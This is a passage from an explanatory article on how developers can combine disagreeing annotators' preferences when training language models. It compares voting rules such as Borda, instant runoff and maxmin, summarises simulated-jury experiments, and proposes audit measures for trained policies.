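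Keeping the voting rule secret offers little protection against manipulation. Conitzer and colleagues note that people have less incentive to manipulate when they don't know the rule or each other's preferences, but warn that developers can't count on this ignorance. Secrecy would also prevent outsiders from checking the procedure. A developer can publish the rule and still make manipulation harder by verifying identities, weighting each person equally and choosing at random which comparisons each person sees.

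### Experiments that compare procedures on the same data

The film-ranking test by Kim and colleagues is the most direct comparison on human preferences. In that test, the pairwise proportional policy preserved more views but won fewer comparisons than a single reward or Nash learning. The test didn't include maxmin, and it used a short list of films.

Freedman compared four voting rules on the same simulated juries: plurality (the response with the most first choices wins), Borda, instant runoff and Copeland. Each juror weighted six moral values, such as care, loyalty and authority. Freedman set the weights by hand to resemble people of the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries. Juries of 30 chose among responses to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft, and Freedman repeated each vote with 200 random juries.

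When all the jurors came from one century, the four rules usually picked the same response in seven of nine cases. When the jurors came from all three centuries, the rules agreed on only one of three questions. On gender equality and marriage, plurality and instant runoff chose the sixteenth-century juries' favourite, while Borda and Copeland chose the twentieth-century favourite, which took a middle position between those of the other two groups.

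The results give only mixed support to Freedman's suggestion that the choice of rule may matter more for diverse juries. Twentieth-century jurors hardly agreed (their average rank correlation was 0.08 or 0.09), yet all four rules picked the same response on every question. Twenty-first-century jurors agreed much more (0.40 to 0.50), but the only two single-century cases where the rules differed were theirs. The structure of the disagreement seems to matter at least as much as its amount.

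The result also depended on who sat on the jury. In the mixed juries on marriage, the most frequent winner under instant runoff won only 41% of the 200 votes. The experiment used simulated jurors and three questions, so it can't show how often real developers would face such a choice.

Wojtowicz and colleagues apply several procedures to real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, language model responses and trolley problems. They have published their code, so other researchers could extend the comparison.

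### Make aggregation a separate step

A developer can compare procedures in this way only if it hasn't already merged everyone's answers. Conitzer and colleagues therefore recommend an explicit aggregation step. They call the result reinforcement learning from *collective* human feedback and describe several versions of it.

In the simplest version, a jury ranks each set of responses, a voting rule combines the rankings into one, and the developer trains the reward model on it. This requires several annotators per prompt. In another version, the developer trains a model to predict a person's ratings from their characteristics, then simulates a representative population and combines the predicted ratings. This needs fewer labels, but its fairness depends on how accurately the model predicts the ratings of each kind of person. In a third version, the developer either holds a simulated vote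 and trains the language model to imitate the winning response, or holds the vote each time a user asks a question.

Conitzer and colleagues recommend feedback questions that are natural to answer, informative about people's values and usable in training. An open text box is natural and informative, but the answers are hard to train on. Asking people to sort responses alphabetically is natural and usable in training, but reveals nothing about their values. They also point out that some of those affected, such as small children and animals, need someone else to speak for them.

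### Five questions for choosing a procedure

1. *Is there a fact of the matter?* If there is, choose annotators for their knowledge and take the majority of independent judgments. The other questions then apply only to disagreements that facts can't settle.
2. *Must there be one answer?* If different users can get different answers, or one answer can present several views, a proportional procedure is possible.
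3. *Are the groups known?* Maxmin requires group labels, or enough linked comparisons per person to find the groups. Without either, the developer is limited to procedures that use pooled preferences or first choices.
4. *Is satisfaction comparable?* Maxmin and average scores both require a common scale. If the developer can't defend one, it should use a rule based on rankings and accept that the rule ignores how strongly people feel.
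5. *How bad is the worst error?* If an answer could seriously harm someone, take it off the list before any vote. If the remaining answers still differ in how much they could hurt a particular group, that favours maxmin.

A developer who needs one answer and has only pooled preferences must choose between majority contests and a single reward. Majority contests make sense when a majority has the right to decide, while a single reward is better when broad acceptability matters more. If the majorities form a cycle, the developer can use a lottery or a published tie-breaking rule.

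For the fasting question, these considerations favour B. The chatbot needs one answer, and a mistake would mainly harm people with eating disorders. A's lead is only ten points, and 45% of people rank it last. The choice of B depends on how much weight the developer gives to the risk of harm relative to the majority's preference, so the developer should state that judgment openly. People with medical knowledge should check all three responses before the developer chooses.

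### Three other prompts

A user asks whether antibiotics cure colds. They don't, because colds are caused by viruses, which antibiotics don't work against. If many annotators believe otherwise, recruiting more people who share the misconception won't help, so the developer should ask several people with medical knowledge and follow the majority. Once the facts are settled, a single reward can handle differences over length and tone.

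Another user asks whether eating meat is wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether such questions have correct answers, but even if they do, a vote among annotators wouldn't prove which answer is correct. Conitzer and colleagues suggest using a voting rule to pick several answers that together represent the annotators, then listing them in the response, so the chatbot doesn't have to give a single verdict. If the response lists three answers, a proportional rule can guarantee a place to any view that more than a quarter of annotators rank first.

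A developer could also build separate systems for people with different moral views. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to diners who split up and go to different restaurants. They warn that separate systems can divide people unnecessarily, that a government may need one system for everybody, and that systems with different goals could conflict.

A third user asks how to build a bomb. The fifth question takes priority over the others, so any response with usable instructions is removed first. Annotators can still help choose between a curt refusal and one that offers safe information about chemistry.

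Maxmin can fail to distinguish between the two refusals even after the developer removes the instructions from the list of responses. If a small group values only the instructions, every remaining response scores 0 for that group, so the lowest score is 0 whatever the policy does. Minimising the largest regret avoids this if the developer measures regret against the best response still on the list. The small group's regret is then always 0, so the other groups' regrets determine the choice.

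### What to measure after training

An audit should cover the trained policy as well as the reward model, because optimisation can magnify small errors.

| Measure | How to compute it | Failure it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate by group | How often each group prefers the new model's answers to the old one's | A good average that hides a badly served group |
| α | The lowest ratio of a view's share of answers to its share of first choices | Views that have disappeared |
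| Share of cycles | Triples of responses with cyclic majorities, and prompts with at least one | A ranking that overrules majorities |
| Unanimity violations | Pairs where the reward model contradicts all annotators | Model features or training data that miss something everyone cares about |
| Change under reweighting | Prompts whose winner changes when the weights do | A result that depends on who was recruited |

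The first two measures show differences that don't appear in an overall win rate. Suppose the original model answers the fasting question with A, B and C equally often, and a tie counts as half a win.

| Policy | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Everyone | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 83% | 17% | 17% | 53% | 0 |
| Always B | 50% | 83% | 50% | 58% | 0 |
| Random annotator | 62% | 40% | 38% | 52% | 1 |
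| Pairwise proportional | 60% | 47% | 40% | 53% | 0.83 |

The policy that always produces A and the pairwise proportional policy both win 53% of comparisons overall. But among groups 2 and 3, always producing A wins only 17%, while the proportional policy wins 47% and 40% respectively.

α is harder to measure in a real language model. Kim and colleagues call this an open problem, because someone has to decide which view each answer expresses. They suggest testing on a small artificial dataset where the developer can read the probabilities directly. Rare views also require large samples. If a view appears in 1% of answers, a sample of 300 misses it completely about 5% of the time.

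Small samples make unanimity look more common than it is. If 95% of the population prefers one response, 20 randomly chosen annotators will all prefer it 36% of the time. A reward model that contradicts those 20 people may still be wrong, but it hasn't necessarily violated a unanimous preference in the population. The developer should collect more judgments on the pairs where the model seems to violate unanimity.

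For the reweighting test, the developer can apply each weighting scheme it considered at the start and also redraw the annotators at random, as Freedman did with juries. If the winner often changes, the developer should report the result as a close decision, not as the public's preference.

Opinions also change after training. Freedman proposes a jury that includes only annotators recruited in the last ω periods, for example the last five years. If the population's values move by at most δ per period, old answers add at most (ω − 1)δ/2 to the gap between the jury's values and the public's. With five periods, this limit is 2δ. A shorter window keeps the jury current but makes it smaller, which increases sampling error. The right length therefore depends on how quickly opinion on the topic changes.
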